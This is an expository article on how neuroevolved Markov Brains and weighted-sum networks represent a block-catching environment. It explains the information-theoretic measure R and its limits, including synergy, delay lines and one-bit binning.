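# What Evolved Neural Networks Represent About Their Environment, and How to Read the Logic That Encodes It

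## What is an evolved network, and what would it mean for one to represent something?

An evolved neural network gets its wiring, weights or logic gates from simulated evolution. A computer program copies candidate networks with random mutations, tests them and lets the better ones leave more copies, often for thousands of generations. Researchers use this method, called neuroevolution, mostly in artificial life, game playing and robotics, where the network usually controls an agent by reading its sensors and driving its motors. Gradient training, the more common method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error, usually by backpropagation. Supervised gradient training needs a correct output for every input, whereas evolution needs only a score for the agent's overall performance, so evolution suits tasks in which nobody knows the right move at each moment.

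The drawback of evolving a controller is that nobody designed it, so it may do its job perfectly while the people who evolved it cannot say which parts of its surroundings it tracks, or how. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) tried to answer both questions for networks of 16 nodes, and a good deal of later work has kept their task, type of network and vocabulary.

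### How a network evolves

Evolution of this kind usually acts on a genome and only indirectly on the network. In the experiments of Marstaller and colleagues, a genome is a list of whole numbers between 0 and 255, about 5,000 of them at the start, and fixed rules translate the list into a network. The program keeps a population of 100 genomes. In each generation, it builds all 100 networks, uses each one to control a simulated agent, and tests the agent from all 80 possible starting conditions of the task. The network's fitness, $w$, is the fraction of trials in which the agent succeeds.

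The program then converts fitness into a score that magnifies small advantages:

$$S = 1.1^{\,80(2w-1)}$$

Every success multiplies the score $S$ by 1.1, and every failure divides it by 1.1. A network that gets 61 trials right scores 21% higher than one that gets 60 right, because it has one more multiplication and one fewer division. The program draws parents for the next generation at random, with chances proportional to $S$, a method called roulette-wheel selection. *Evaluating a Novel Neuroevolution and Neural Architecture Search System* (2025) describes a common alternative, tournament selection, in which the program typically picks two candidates at random and the fitter one reproduces.

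Copying introduces the mutations. Each number in the genome has a 0.5% chance of changing to a random value. There is also a 2% chance that the genome loses a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers, and a 5% chance that a stretch of that length is duplicated somewhere else in the genome. Because duplications outnumber deletions, genomes tend to grow, and the program caps them at 20,000 numbers. Marstaller and colleagues ran this loop for 10,000 generations, 200 times for each type of network. With the networks of logic gates described below, only 18 of the 200 runs ended in a perfect player.

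Each genome in these experiments has exactly one parent, so investigators can trace a successful network at the end of a run back to the random genome it descended from. This chain of ancestors is the line of descent. The choice of starting network from the final population hardly matters, because the ancestries soon merge when traced back. Investigators can rebuild any ancestor on the line, put it back in the simulated world and measure it, which biologists cannot do with a brain.

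Other algorithms don't leave such a clear record. NEAT, a widely used method from 2002 that evolves a network's connections along with its weights, can combine genes from two parents, so a network no longer has a single chain of ancestors. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) used NEAT to evolve 150 agents at a time, breeding each generation from the best 15. Evolution can also be combined with gradient training in the same network. The agents in this study learned during their lives through 1,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, but their offspring inherited only the weights the parents were born with.

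### Weighted sums and logic gates

In a conventional artificial neural network, a node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and squashes the total into a fixed range:

$$m = \tanh\Big(\sum_j w_j m_j\Big)$$

With two inputs that both equal 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.3, the sum is 0.5 and the node's new value is about 0.46. Such a network keeps no information from one update to the next unless some values loop back. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) created this loop by adding ten nodes whose values the program copies from the output layer to the input layer after every update. Every node in their network receives input from every node in the previous layer, whereas Marstaller and colleagues had let evolution determine which nodes feed into which.

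Markov Brains do without weighted sums, at least in their classic form. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, describe one as a row of nodes, the state buffer, plus a set of gates. In the block-catching experiments each node is either 0 or 1. A gate reads a few nodes, looks up the pattern in its table and writes the result into a few nodes, possibly the same ones. All gates act at once, and together they produce the next state of the buffer. Gates can be probabilistic, which is where the name comes from (hidden Markov models are a standard statistical tool for processes with unseen states), but the studies of block catching mostly use deterministic gates, where a given input always yields the same output. Here is the table of a small one with two inputs and two outputs:

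| Input A | Input B | Output 1 (AND) | Output 2 (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Output 1 is on only if both inputs are on. Output 2 is on if exactly one of them is.

What such a gate does for an agent depends on the wiring. Suppose input A is a hidden node, input B is a sensor, output 1 drives a motor, and output 2 writes back into the hidden node. The hidden node starts at 0. The first time the sensor comes on, the node flips to 1. The second time, it flips back to 0 and the motor fires. The circuit therefore acts on every second detection, no matter how much time passes between them. Nodes in a Markov Brain reset to 0 unless a gate writes to them, so the network can keep a value only by rewriting it at each step. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* likewise notes that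 although the network's next state depends only on its current one, a node that repeatedly writes into itself or another node gives the network a memory.

The genome is a list of numbers in which each gene encodes one gate. The program reads along the list until it meets a start codon, 42 followed by 213, which marks the beginning of a gene. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has (one to four of each), the following ones specify the nodes it reads from and writes to, and the rest fill in its table. A random pair of numbers has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being a start codon, so a random genome of 5,000 numbers will usually contain no gates. Marstaller and colleagues inserted four start codons by hand to get evolution going. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, left them out to avoid giving their networks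 arbitrary first connections. They accepted that evolution would take longer and ran it for 60,000 generations.

### The block-catching task

Most of these networks evolved to play a simple game based on an experiment by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, whose agents had to tell falling circles from falling diamonds. Marstaller and colleagues used blocks instead. The world is a grid 20 units wide and 20 high whose left and right edges join, so anything that leaves one side comes back on the other. The agent sits on the bottom row. One block at a time falls from the top, moving one unit down and one unit sideways at every step, always in the same direction. The agent must catch small blocks, which are two units wide, and avoid large ones, which are four units wide. It has caught a block if any part of the block overlaps it at step 20. The 80 trials cover every combination of 20 starting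 positions, two block sizes and two directions.

The agent is six units wide and has four upward-facing sensors, two at each end, with a blind gap of two units in the middle. A sensor is on when any part of a block is directly above it, at any height. At each step, two motor nodes move the agent one unit left or right, or leave it in place.

Later studies used the same idea with different dimensions. Hintze and colleagues dropped their blocks from a height of 32 in a world 16 wide, which gives 64 trials. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* added blocks of size three and made the correct response depend on direction as well as size. Albantakis and colleagues used smaller agents, three units wide with two sensors and four hidden nodes, and *Phi fluctuates with surprisal* still used falling blocks and brains of that size.

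The gap between the sensors is what makes the game hard. As the block slides past overhead, only eight sensor patterns can occur, and one can count how many of the 20 relative positions of each block produce each pattern (1 means on, reading from left to right):

| Sensor pattern | Positions, small block | Positions, large block |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 14 | 11 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 3 |
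| 0100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | 1 |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1 | 3 |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 |

Marstaller and colleagues point out that three patterns reveal the block's size. The pattern 0110 can only come from a large block, and 0100 and 0010 can only come from a small one. These patterns cover 3 of the 40 combinations of size and position. In the other 37, the agent could be looking at either block or at nothing. No single pattern reveals the block's direction, because blocks drifting left and right pass through the same positions.

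The agent can learn more from a sequence of sensor patterns than from a single one. If it stands still while a small block drifts to the right, the pattern 1100 lasts one step and then changes to 0100. With a large block, 1100 lasts three steps and then changes to 0110. To use this difference, the agent has to retain information from earlier steps. It also has to account for its own movement, because the pattern stays the same if it moves right with the block and changes twice as fast if it moves left. Marstaller and colleagues report that no agent can solve their version of the task without memory, though they do not show the supporting data. Albantakis and colleagues varied how much memory the task requires. In their easiest game, the agent must catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. A single sensor pattern can reveal the size, so the agent needs memory only to determine the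 block's direction. In the hardest game, it must catch sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which requires combining sensor patterns from at least three time steps.

### Measuring information with coins

To say how much a glance tells the agent, or how much a hidden node holds about a block, these studies use Shannon's information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone looks:

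$$H(X) = -\sum_i p(x_i)\log_2 p(x_i)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X{:}Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

where $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If $Y$ is an honest written record of a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit. If $Y$ is a toss of some other coin, it is 0. The relation runs equally in both directions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of smoke and fire: smoke carries information about fire, and by the same formula fire carries just as much about smoke.

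Conditional mutual information, $I(X{:}Y|Z)$, is the information $X$ and $Y$ share once a third variable $Z$ is known. It can be smaller or larger than the unconditional mutual information, $I(X{:}Y)$. If two people write down the result of the same fair coin toss, either note carries 1 bit about the coin, but the second adds nothing once the first is known, so the conditional information is 0. It is larger when $X$ and $Y$ are separate fair coin tosses and $Z$ records only whether they match. The two coins share no information with each other, but once $Z$ is known, seeing one determines the other, so the conditional information is 1 bit.

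The same arithmetic applies to the block-catching agent. The block's size carries 1 bit of information when small and large blocks are equally common. If all 20 positions are equally likely, the counts in the table above give about 0.12 bits of mutual information between the sensor pattern and the block's size, and exactly zero between the pattern and the direction of drift. Any other information a perfect player uses must have accumulated inside the network or come from how the player has positioned itself.

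### Two senses of "representation"

The word "represent" has two meanings, and the two research communities involved use it differently. Whether a hidden node that shares information with the block's size also represents that size depends on which meaning is intended.

In machine learning, a representation is an encoding of the input. For example, a network might transform an image into a list of numbers that makes the image easier to classify, and that list is its representation of the image. The word is used broadly. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes one usage in which any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of the data. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Yetman objects that the word then has little theoretical use, since every causal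 step between input and output qualifies.

Cognitive scientists usually mean something narrower, an internal stand-in for a thing in the world. The standard definition comes from the philosopher John Haugeland. Clark and Toribio (1994) adopt it in *Doing without representing?*, and Facchin restates it in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* as three conditions: the system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present; it does so by using something else as a stand-in; and the stand-in belongs to a general scheme of representation. Facchin objects, with some justice, that the last condition makes the definition circular, but the first two are clear enough to work with. Clark and Toribio's example is a macaque that avoids fighting a rival it once saw grooming a high-ranking female. The grooming is long over, so no current signal can be steering the monkey away.

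They called such problems "representation-hungry" and described two kinds, one where the relevant thing is absent and one where it is present but its signals vary so much that no single signal identifies it. Block catching seems to involve both. A small block above the blind gap produces no signal, and six different sensor patterns correspond to a large block, five of which can also occur when the block is small, in or out of sight. This does not prove that an agent needs stand-ins to play well, and philosophers such as Facchin deny that the argument from representation-hungry problems supports that conclusion at all.

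Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, reports wide agreement among theorists that reliable covariation is not enough for representation, because a representation must be able to be wrong. The usual remedy is to add a function. When a process uses a state, the state represents whatever it was selected to carry information about for that process, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that information. Bechtel borrows an extreme case from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks because its function is to signal them. The selection history of a brain is mostly guesswork, but an evolved network's line of descent records that history in full, mutation by mutation, so these networks are unusually good test cases for theories that base representation on selected function.

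Marstaller and colleagues side with the cognitive scientists. They define representation as information about relevant features of the environment that an agent holds in its internal states beyond what its sensors currently show, and they use that definition to build a measure, R, in bits. They add that representations in this sense can misrepresent, whereas sensor readings cannot. The definition allows for this, but the amount of information isn't enough to distinguish an error from a truth. A node that is on for every large block and off for every small one carries one full bit about size, and so does a node that does the reverse. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The person's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone's, but the person still reaches to the wrong side. Deciding whether either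 node is mistaken requires looking at how the rest of the network uses its value.

### Which features, and by what logic

There are therefore two things to find out about an evolved network: which features of its environment it represents, and what logical rules its wiring applies to them. Finding one does not give you the other. In the toy circuit above, the rule is that the hidden node's next value is the XOR of its present value and the sensor. The feature the node represents is whether the sensor has been on an odd number of times. With a single gate, it is easy to work out the feature from the rule. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) discusses evolved block-catchers with at most eight nodes. Every gate is known and every move can be computed in advance, but she still finds it "notoriously difficult" to compress what they do into a simple description of their strategy.

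Albantakis also raises a difficulty with the question about features, which is that an investigator has to list the features before measuring anything. Someone who knows the rules of the game would naturally choose size, side and direction of drift. But evolution did not have to produce networks that divide the world in the same way, and a network might track a mixture, such as "large and drifting left, or else out of sight", that no investigator thought to list.

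## How can a network's own knowledge be told apart from what its sensors show?

While a large block is over the agent's sensors, many nodes in the network may share information with the block's size just because the sensors do. A node wired straight to a sensor repeats whatever the sensor shows. To leave out such echoes, Marstaller and colleagues ask how much the internal states would add for someone who could already read the sensors:

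$$R = I(E{:}M|S)$$

$E$ is the state of the environment, $S$ the state of the sensors and $M$ the state of the network's other nodes. In both the 2013 version of their study and the earlier preprint, $M$ covers the ten hidden nodes and the two motor nodes, because gates can read motor nodes and so use them as memory. Hintze and colleagues count only the hidden nodes.

R is calculated by grouping all the moments at which the sensors showed the same pattern, measuring the information between $E$ and $M$ within each group, and averaging the results, with more weight given to common patterns. The sensors don't vary within a group, so a node that only copies them doesn't vary either and contributes nothing to R.

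The block and agent can be in 1,600 different configurations, so Marstaller and colleagues first simplify the environment to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is large, and which way it drifts. They acknowledge that this list reflects their own view of what matters. One can compute R for all four features together or for each separately.

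The first feature, whether any sensor is on, is an odd choice because the sensors themselves determine it. If $E$ and $S$ are recorded at the same moment, internal states can add no information about the feature, so its R is zero by construction. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, drops the feature because agents typically don't evolve a representation of it.

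### Deriving the formula

Conditional mutual information is ordinary mutual information with every entropy conditioned on $S$:

$$I(E{:}M|S) = H(E|S) + H(M|S) - H(E,M|S)$$

The uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $S$ is known is the joint uncertainty minus that of $S$ alone, $H(X|S) = H(X,S) - H(S)$. Substituting this three times gives

$$R = H(E,S) + H(M,S) - H(S) - H(E,M,S)$$

Kirkpatrick recommends this form for computation, since it needs only four entropies and leaves less room for rounding error. Marstaller and colleagues use a longer one. To reach it, replace $H(E,S)$ with $H(E) + H(S) - I(S{:}E)$, and $H(M,S)$ with $H(M) + H(S) - I(S{:}M)$:

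$$R = H_{\text{corr}} - I(S{:}E) - I(S{:}M)$$

$$H_{\text{corr}} = H(E) + H(M) + H(S) - H(E,M,S)$$

$H_{\text{corr}}$ is the total correlation, which is zero when the three variables are independent and grows with any kind of dependence among them. The formula subtracts from this total what the sensors share with the environment and what they share with the internal states.

R also can't exceed $H(E|S)$, the uncertainty about the environment that remains once the sensor states are known. A single sensor pattern gives only about 0.12 bits about size and none about direction, so R can be at most about 0.88 bits for size and 1 bit for direction.

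### Counting states in recorded behaviour

All these entropies require probabilities, which investigators get by counting. They let the evolved agent play in its simulated world again and record the state of every node and of the environment at each step. If a sensor pattern appears in two of ten recorded steps, its probability is 0.2. They count combinations of states in the same way to get joint probabilities, and a combination that never appears gets a probability of zero.

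Eighty trials of 20 steps give 1,600 recordings, fewer than the 4,096 possible joint patterns of twelve binary nodes. Kirkpatrick calls such counts an approximation, but the frequencies are exact when the gates are deterministic and the trials cover every starting condition, because the recordings then contain everything the agent will ever do in that world. With noisy sensors, probabilistic gates or only a selection of trials, the frequencies are estimates, and too few recordings tend to push R up. In the extreme case, every recorded moment has a unique pattern of internal states, which identifies the moment and therefore the state of the environment, whatever the network is doing.

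The counts also depend on how the agent moves. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* describes an agent that perfectly plays the harder game, which has six kinds of block. In the last quarter of each fall, the paper reports, this agent has moved to where its third sensor is on only for blocks of size three drifting right, and all its sensors are off for the other five kinds. The third sensor then carries 0.65 bits about which block is falling. The agent's own movements put that information there, but none of it counts towards R, because R leaves out whatever the sensors show. This network no longer used its sensors by then, but R would underrate an agent that did use its position to store information.

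### Four one-bit cases

Small examples show when the formula gives a high value. In each, $E$ is the direction of drift (1 for right and 0 for left, equally likely), and the network has one sensor and one hidden node.

The first example is a camera, which Marstaller and colleagues use to illustrate what they want to exclude. The sensor $S$ shows the direction $E$ and the hidden node $M$ copies the sensor, so all three are always equal. The node carries a full bit about the direction, but someone who can see the sensor learns nothing more about the direction from the node.

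In the second case, the network detected the direction earlier and the sensor is now blank. The hidden node still holds the direction, and R is 1 bit.

The third is a delay line. The sensor shows the direction at the first step and random values after that. A gate copies the sensor into the hidden node, so the node lags the sensor by one step. At the second step, the node holds the direction while the sensor shows a random value, and R is again 1 bit. At the third step, the node holds the random value from the second step, and R is 0.

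In the last case, the hidden node $M$ holds $E$ XOR $S$, where the sensor $S$ shows a random bit unrelated to the direction $E$. A network could reach this state by combining a remembered direction with its current sensor value and keeping only the result, provided the sensor then stays the same for another step. The four equally likely combinations of $E$, $S$ and $M$ are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Like the earlier record of whether two coins match, the node alone gives no information about the direction, but the direction can be worked out exactly from the node and the sensor together.

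| Case | I(E:M) | I(S:E) | I(S:M) | Total correlation | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Remembered direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay line, second step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E XOR S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The camera and the remembered direction come out as they should. The other two are harder to accept as representations, for different reasons.

### Memory that is only readable with the sensors

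In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) describe R as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed". This fits the remembered direction but not the XOR node, whose state gives no information about the block unless the sensor's state is also known. They also describe R as the correlation between internal states and the world, minus what comes from the sensors. That doesn't fit the XOR node either, because R is 1 even though there is no correlation to subtract from.

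James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, trace this kind of misreading to a general mistake about conditional mutual information, which is to treat conditioning on a variable as subtracting its influence. Conditioning can create dependence as well as remove it. They mainly criticize transfer entropy, but they extend the criticism to measures based on conditional mutual information in general, and R is such a measure.

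A scheme by Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, makes the problem precise. (Beer is the Randall Beer whose falling circles and diamonds inspired the block-catching task.) It splits what two sources tell about a third variable into four parts. If the sources are the internal states and the sensors, and the third variable is the environment, the parts are what only the internal states provide ($U_M$), what only the sensors provide ($U_S$), what either provides by itself (the redundant part, $\text{Red}$), and what only the two together provide (the synergistic part, $\text{Syn}$). Then

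$$I(E{:}M) = U_M + \text{Red}$$

$$R = I(E{:}M|S) = U_M + \text{Syn}$$

Conditioning on the sensors removes the redundant part, as intended, but also adds the synergistic part. R therefore includes both the information the network holds on its own and the information that can be read from it only together with the sensors. The camera's bit is all redundant, the remembered direction is all unique to the network, and the XOR node's bit is all synergistic.

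The difference between the two equations, $I(E{:}M) - R$, is the triple information $I(E{:}M{:}S)$. *Quantifying unique information* (2013) describes this as shared minus synergistic information, so it is negative whenever synergy is larger. Hintze and colleagues report that in practice it is "for the most part negative", so synergy like that in the XOR case matters in practice. If the triple information is −0.3 bits, for example, synergy must make up at least 0.3 bits of R.

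Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from a representation. A block-catching agent always has its sensors, and a single XOR gate reading the sensor and the hidden node would recover the direction, so the information is there for the network to use. On the other hand, Marstaller and colleagues introduce representations as internal models that can guide an agent even without sensory information, and the XOR node can't do that. Yetman draws the line elsewhere. One of his conditions for a state to represent a feature is that the two share ordinary mutual information. The camera's node meets this condition and the XOR node alone does not, which is the reverse of the verdict from R. (Yetman also allows a collection of states to do the representing, and the XOR node together with the sensor would qualify.)

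Separating the unique part from the synergistic part requires a further definition, and James and colleagues noted in 2015 that none was broadly accepted. *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) proposes replacing $M$ with an imaginary variable $M'$ that has the same statistical relation to $E$ but no other link to $S$, and taking $I(M'{:}E|S)$ as the unique part. The XOR node is 0 or 1 equally often whichever way the block drifts, so $M'$ is pure noise and the unique part is 0. For the remembered direction, $M'$ still equals $E$, so the unique part is the full bit.

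*Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) uses a more cautious quantity called intrinsic mutual information. To calculate it here, we blur the sensor readings in every possible way, from not at all to completely, and keep the lowest value of the conditional information. The conditional information is R with no blurring and $I(E{:}M)$ with complete blurring, so the lowest value is never larger than either. For the four cases it is 0, 1, 1 and 0. An investigator who doesn't want to choose among these definitions can at least report $I(E{:}M)$ next to R, which is enough to identify the XOR node.

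The delay line still scores 1 on all of these measures.

### A delay line with no purpose

Suppose no gate reads the delay line's hidden node. A chance mutation could have produced the node, and removing it would not change how the agent plays. The node still scores 1 bit, because it stores a fact about the block that the sensors no longer show.

Marstaller and colleagues give two reasons for not calling a camera's states representations: the camera's sensor inputs fully determine them, and they have no function for the camera. The formula tests for neither condition. It takes into account only present sensor readings, so a camera that keeps its picture after someone puts the lens cap back on counts as having representations, even though it is just a delay line. Being fully determined by sensor inputs also can't be what rules out representation, because a deterministic Markov Brain that starts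 each trial with all its nodes at 0 has internal states that depend entirely on its past sensor readings, even if it plays perfectly.

The remaining criterion is function, and a circuit's function depends on its surroundings. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* includes a second task in which a network must repeat each bit it receives after delays of one, three, five, seven and eight steps. The simplest network shown that does this perfectly is just a delay line, which passes the bits from node to node. The delay line is the whole solution to this task, but in a block-catcher the same wiring might be a leftover with no use, even though it could hold identical information.

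Marstaller and colleagues evolve the networks and show separately that R correlates with fitness, so they don't rely on R itself to establish function. They argue that agents respond to a sufficiently complex task by evolving representations of their environment. At the end of their runs, the rank correlation between R and fitness was 0.55 for Markov Brains, but −0.10 for networks of weighted sums, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

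The correlation between R and fitness is better evidence about a population of networks than about any one of them. If networks with high R tend to play well, much of the information they hold is probably useful. But the correlation doesn't show that a particular node in a particular network guides any movement, and an excellent player could contain a delay line that serves no purpose. Schossau and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, accept that high R and high fitness don't always occur together. They write that one agent might represent an approaching threat without responding to it, and another might do well using only its sensors. They consider this an advantage because they want to reward R alongside fitness during evolution, and a measure that only restated fitness would add nothing. Showing that a network uses the information it holds requires other tests, such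 as disabling nodes.

The word "relevant" in the definition of representation has a similar problem, because R covers whichever features the investigator puts into $E$, relevant or not. Kirkpatrick imagines blocks in two colours, where colour doesn't affect which ones the agent should catch. An investigator who included colour in $E$ would count a network's memory of it as representation.

There is also a choice about time. If the direction changed at random at every step, the delay line would hold the previous direction and tell nothing about the present one. R as defined above would be 0. Marstaller and colleagues therefore also compute versions that compare present internal states with earlier states of the environment:

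$$R_{t-1} = I(E_{t-1}{:}M_t|S_t)$$

In this version, the delay line again scores 1 bit. So a low R can mean either that the network holds no information or that its information is slightly out of date.

### Cutting continuous values to one bit

Counting works directly for Markov Brains, whose nodes are 0 or 1. In a network of weighted sums, a hidden node can take any value between −1 and 1, so Marstaller and colleagues turn every value below zero into 0 and every other value into 1 before counting. They state that this introduces no bias into R.

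Their argument rests on how entropy behaves when one sorts a continuous variable into bins. If the bins are narrow, sorting $X$ into bins of $n$-bit resolution gives an entropy of about

$$H(X) \approx h(X) + n$$

where $h(X)$ is the differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. Finer bins therefore raise every entropy. But suppose the resolutions for the environment, internal states and sensors are $n_E$, $n_M$ and $n_S$ bits. In the total correlation, the three separate entropies together gain $n_E + n_M + n_S$, and the joint entropy, which the formula subtracts, gains the same amount. The extra bits cancel, and they cancel in $I(S{:}E)$ and $I(S{:}M)$ too.

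This is correct as the bins become very narrow, and Marstaller and colleagues say that the match is exact only in that limit. But they divide a node's whole range into just two bins, the fewest that are useful. For example, a node might settle at 0.3 when the block drifts left and at 0.8 when it drifts right, while the sensors are blank. The node carries 1 bit about direction, but dividing its range at zero turns both values into 1 and loses that bit.

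The cut can make R too low but not too high, because the cut value is a function of the original value and processing a value can't add information about the environment to it. This affects a comparison in the 2013 study, where Markov Brains evolved a higher R than networks of weighted sums. Marstaller and colleagues attributed the gap to the difference in fitness and used the proof to rule out the cut as a cause. The proof doesn't rule out the cut, which may have caused some of the gap by destroying information that the weighted-sum networks held.

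Finer bins would discard less information, but they would also push R towards its ceiling, for the reason given earlier. With 16 bins for each of twelve nodes, there would be about 280 trillion possible joint patterns and still only 1,600 recordings, so almost every recording would have its own pattern. R would also reflect differences in the third decimal place that the network may have no way of using.

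The position of the cut also matters. Hintze and Adami used to cut each node at its median value, but *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) drops this method because it makes every node look as variable as possible. For example, a node that stays near −0.9 nine times out of ten and jumps to 0.9 the tenth time has two states with an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A median cut puts half of the values on each side, so it splits the values near −0.9 by tiny fluctuations and gives an entropy of 1 bit. Hintze and Adami now use k-means clustering, which sorts similar values into two groups and cuts between them. This would also separate the two states of the node that sits at 0.3 and 0.8.

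Even with one bit per node, the number of joint patterns grows quickly as nodes are added. Hintze and Adami studied a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its 20 hidden nodes have about a million possible patterns, but they had only 60,000 training images. They argue that the errors stay small in their case because they only need to know which of ten digits the image shows, which has an entropy of 3.32 bits.

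*Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* uses networks of weighted sums. After every update, the program turns each memory value into 0 or 1 before feeding it back, so the network itself works with the bits that the investigators count. Earlier work had found that such networks catch blocks better with binary memory than with continuous memory. The result therefore describes a network with memory made binary in this way, not an ordinary recurrent network.

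### High scores from idle memory

A Markov Brain's nodes reset to 0 by default, so any memory it has must evolve. A recurrent network of weighted sums has some memory automatically, because traces of old sensor readings keep circulating through its loop whether or not they are useful.

One node with arbitrary weights is enough to see this. Suppose it receives 0.5 times a sensor value plus 0.9 times its own previous value. The sensor gives +1 for a block drifting right or −1 for one drifting left, and then goes silent at 0. For the block drifting right, the node's values are

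$$\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46, \quad \tanh(0.9 \times 0.46) \approx 0.39, \quad \tanh(0.9 \times 0.39) \approx 0.34$$

and so on. For the block drifting left they are the same with a minus sign. The values shrink, but their sign never changes, so after the cut at zero the node still carries the direction perfectly. R is 1 bit at every silent step, although nothing has selected these weights. If the node's connection to the motors is too weak to tip any movement, the agent will behave as if the information were not there.

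This is more likely in larger networks. Adding a node to $M$ can never lower R, because the other nodes still carry the same information about the environment. In a large network with random connections, each node combines past sensor readings slightly differently, so together the nodes may distinguish most of the histories the agent has been through. R can then come close to its maximum before evolution or training has taught the network to do anything.

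The block-catching studies show signs of this. Marstaller and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, without showing the data, in which networks with a fixed layered structure had a nearly constant R even as their fitness rose. Hintze and colleagues offer the same explanation for recurrent networks, saying that their design probably gives them some internal information from the start and that they have to evolve the ability to use it.

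It therefore helps to know what R would be without selection. Marstaller and colleagues measured R in 100,000 random networks of each of their two types, but they seeded each genome with only four start codons, so these networks had few gates and sparse connections. A fully connected recurrent network should be compared with a network of the same size and structure that has random weights.

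## Which features of the environment do evolved networks turn out to represent?

Marstaller and colleagues calculated R for their four features together and for each one separately. The separate values are

$$R_{\text{hit}} = I(E_0{:}M|S), \qquad R_{LR} = I(E_1{:}M|S)$$

$$R_{4/2} = I(E_2{:}M|S), \qquad R_{+/-} = I(E_3{:}M|S)$$

where $E_0$ is whether any sensor is on, $E_1$ the block's side, $E_2$ its size and $E_3$ its direction of drift. Left and right need a convention because the edges of the world join. A block centred over the agent counts as left and one exactly ten units away counts as right, which gives each side ten of the 20 positions.

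The formula also works for a single node. For example, $I(E_1{:}M_{12}|S)$ is the amount of left-or-right information in node 12. Computing this for every feature and node gives a table with features as rows and nodes as columns. Most later work on these networks starts from such a table.

### The 2013 experiment

The Markov Brains and the networks of weighted sums had the same 16 nodes. If exactly one of the two motor nodes was on, the agent moved one unit to that node's side; otherwise it stayed still. The genome encoded logic gates and weighted-sum units in nearly the same way, so mutations could rewire both kinds of network about as freely. But mutations had very different effects on what the two kinds of unit computed, so Marstaller and colleagues warn against comparing how fast the networks evolved.

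An agent that never moves makes 36 correct choices out of 80. For each of the two directions of drift, it catches a small block from 7 of the 20 starting positions and avoids a large one from 11. The 100,000 random networks of each kind provide a second baseline. Very few of them played well, and the two kinds had similar distributions of fitness and R, so neither started with an advantage.

The 200 runs of each kind ended as follows.

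| | Markov Brains | Weighted-sum networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached perfect play | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best score | 80 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Rank correlation between R and fitness across runs | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| p-value of the correlation | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.15 |

The weighted-sum networks were still improving when the runs stopped, so 77 is not necessarily the best they can do.

Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness in both kinds of network. Average R and average fitness did both rise over the 10,000 generations, but any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated, whatever the reason. The correlations in the table are more informative because they compare finished networks with one another. In that comparison, higher R went with better play only among Markov Brains, though the one-bit cut may have hidden a similar relationship among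 weighted-sum networks.

Marstaller and colleagues suspect that weighted-sum networks have trouble forming memories. They argue that a unit that adds its inputs and squashes the total behaves roughly like an AND gate with many inputs, whereas a logic gate can compute any function that fits in its table. Later results make it unlikely that weighted sums themselves were the obstacle. Hintze and colleagues evolved weighted-sum networks with a built-in feedback loop for retaining information, and 130 of their 400 runs reached perfect play, compared with 154 of 400 for Markov Brains. These success rates can't be compared directly with those from 2013, because the world was narrower and the agent had 32 steps instead of 20.

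### What single nodes hold

Marstaller and colleagues followed six nodes of one perfect Markov Brain along its line of descent to find out which features a successful network represents. Some nodes mostly held information about one feature, while others held information about several. The amount of information a node held about a feature also changed over the generations, and could be lower in a later generation than in an earlier one.

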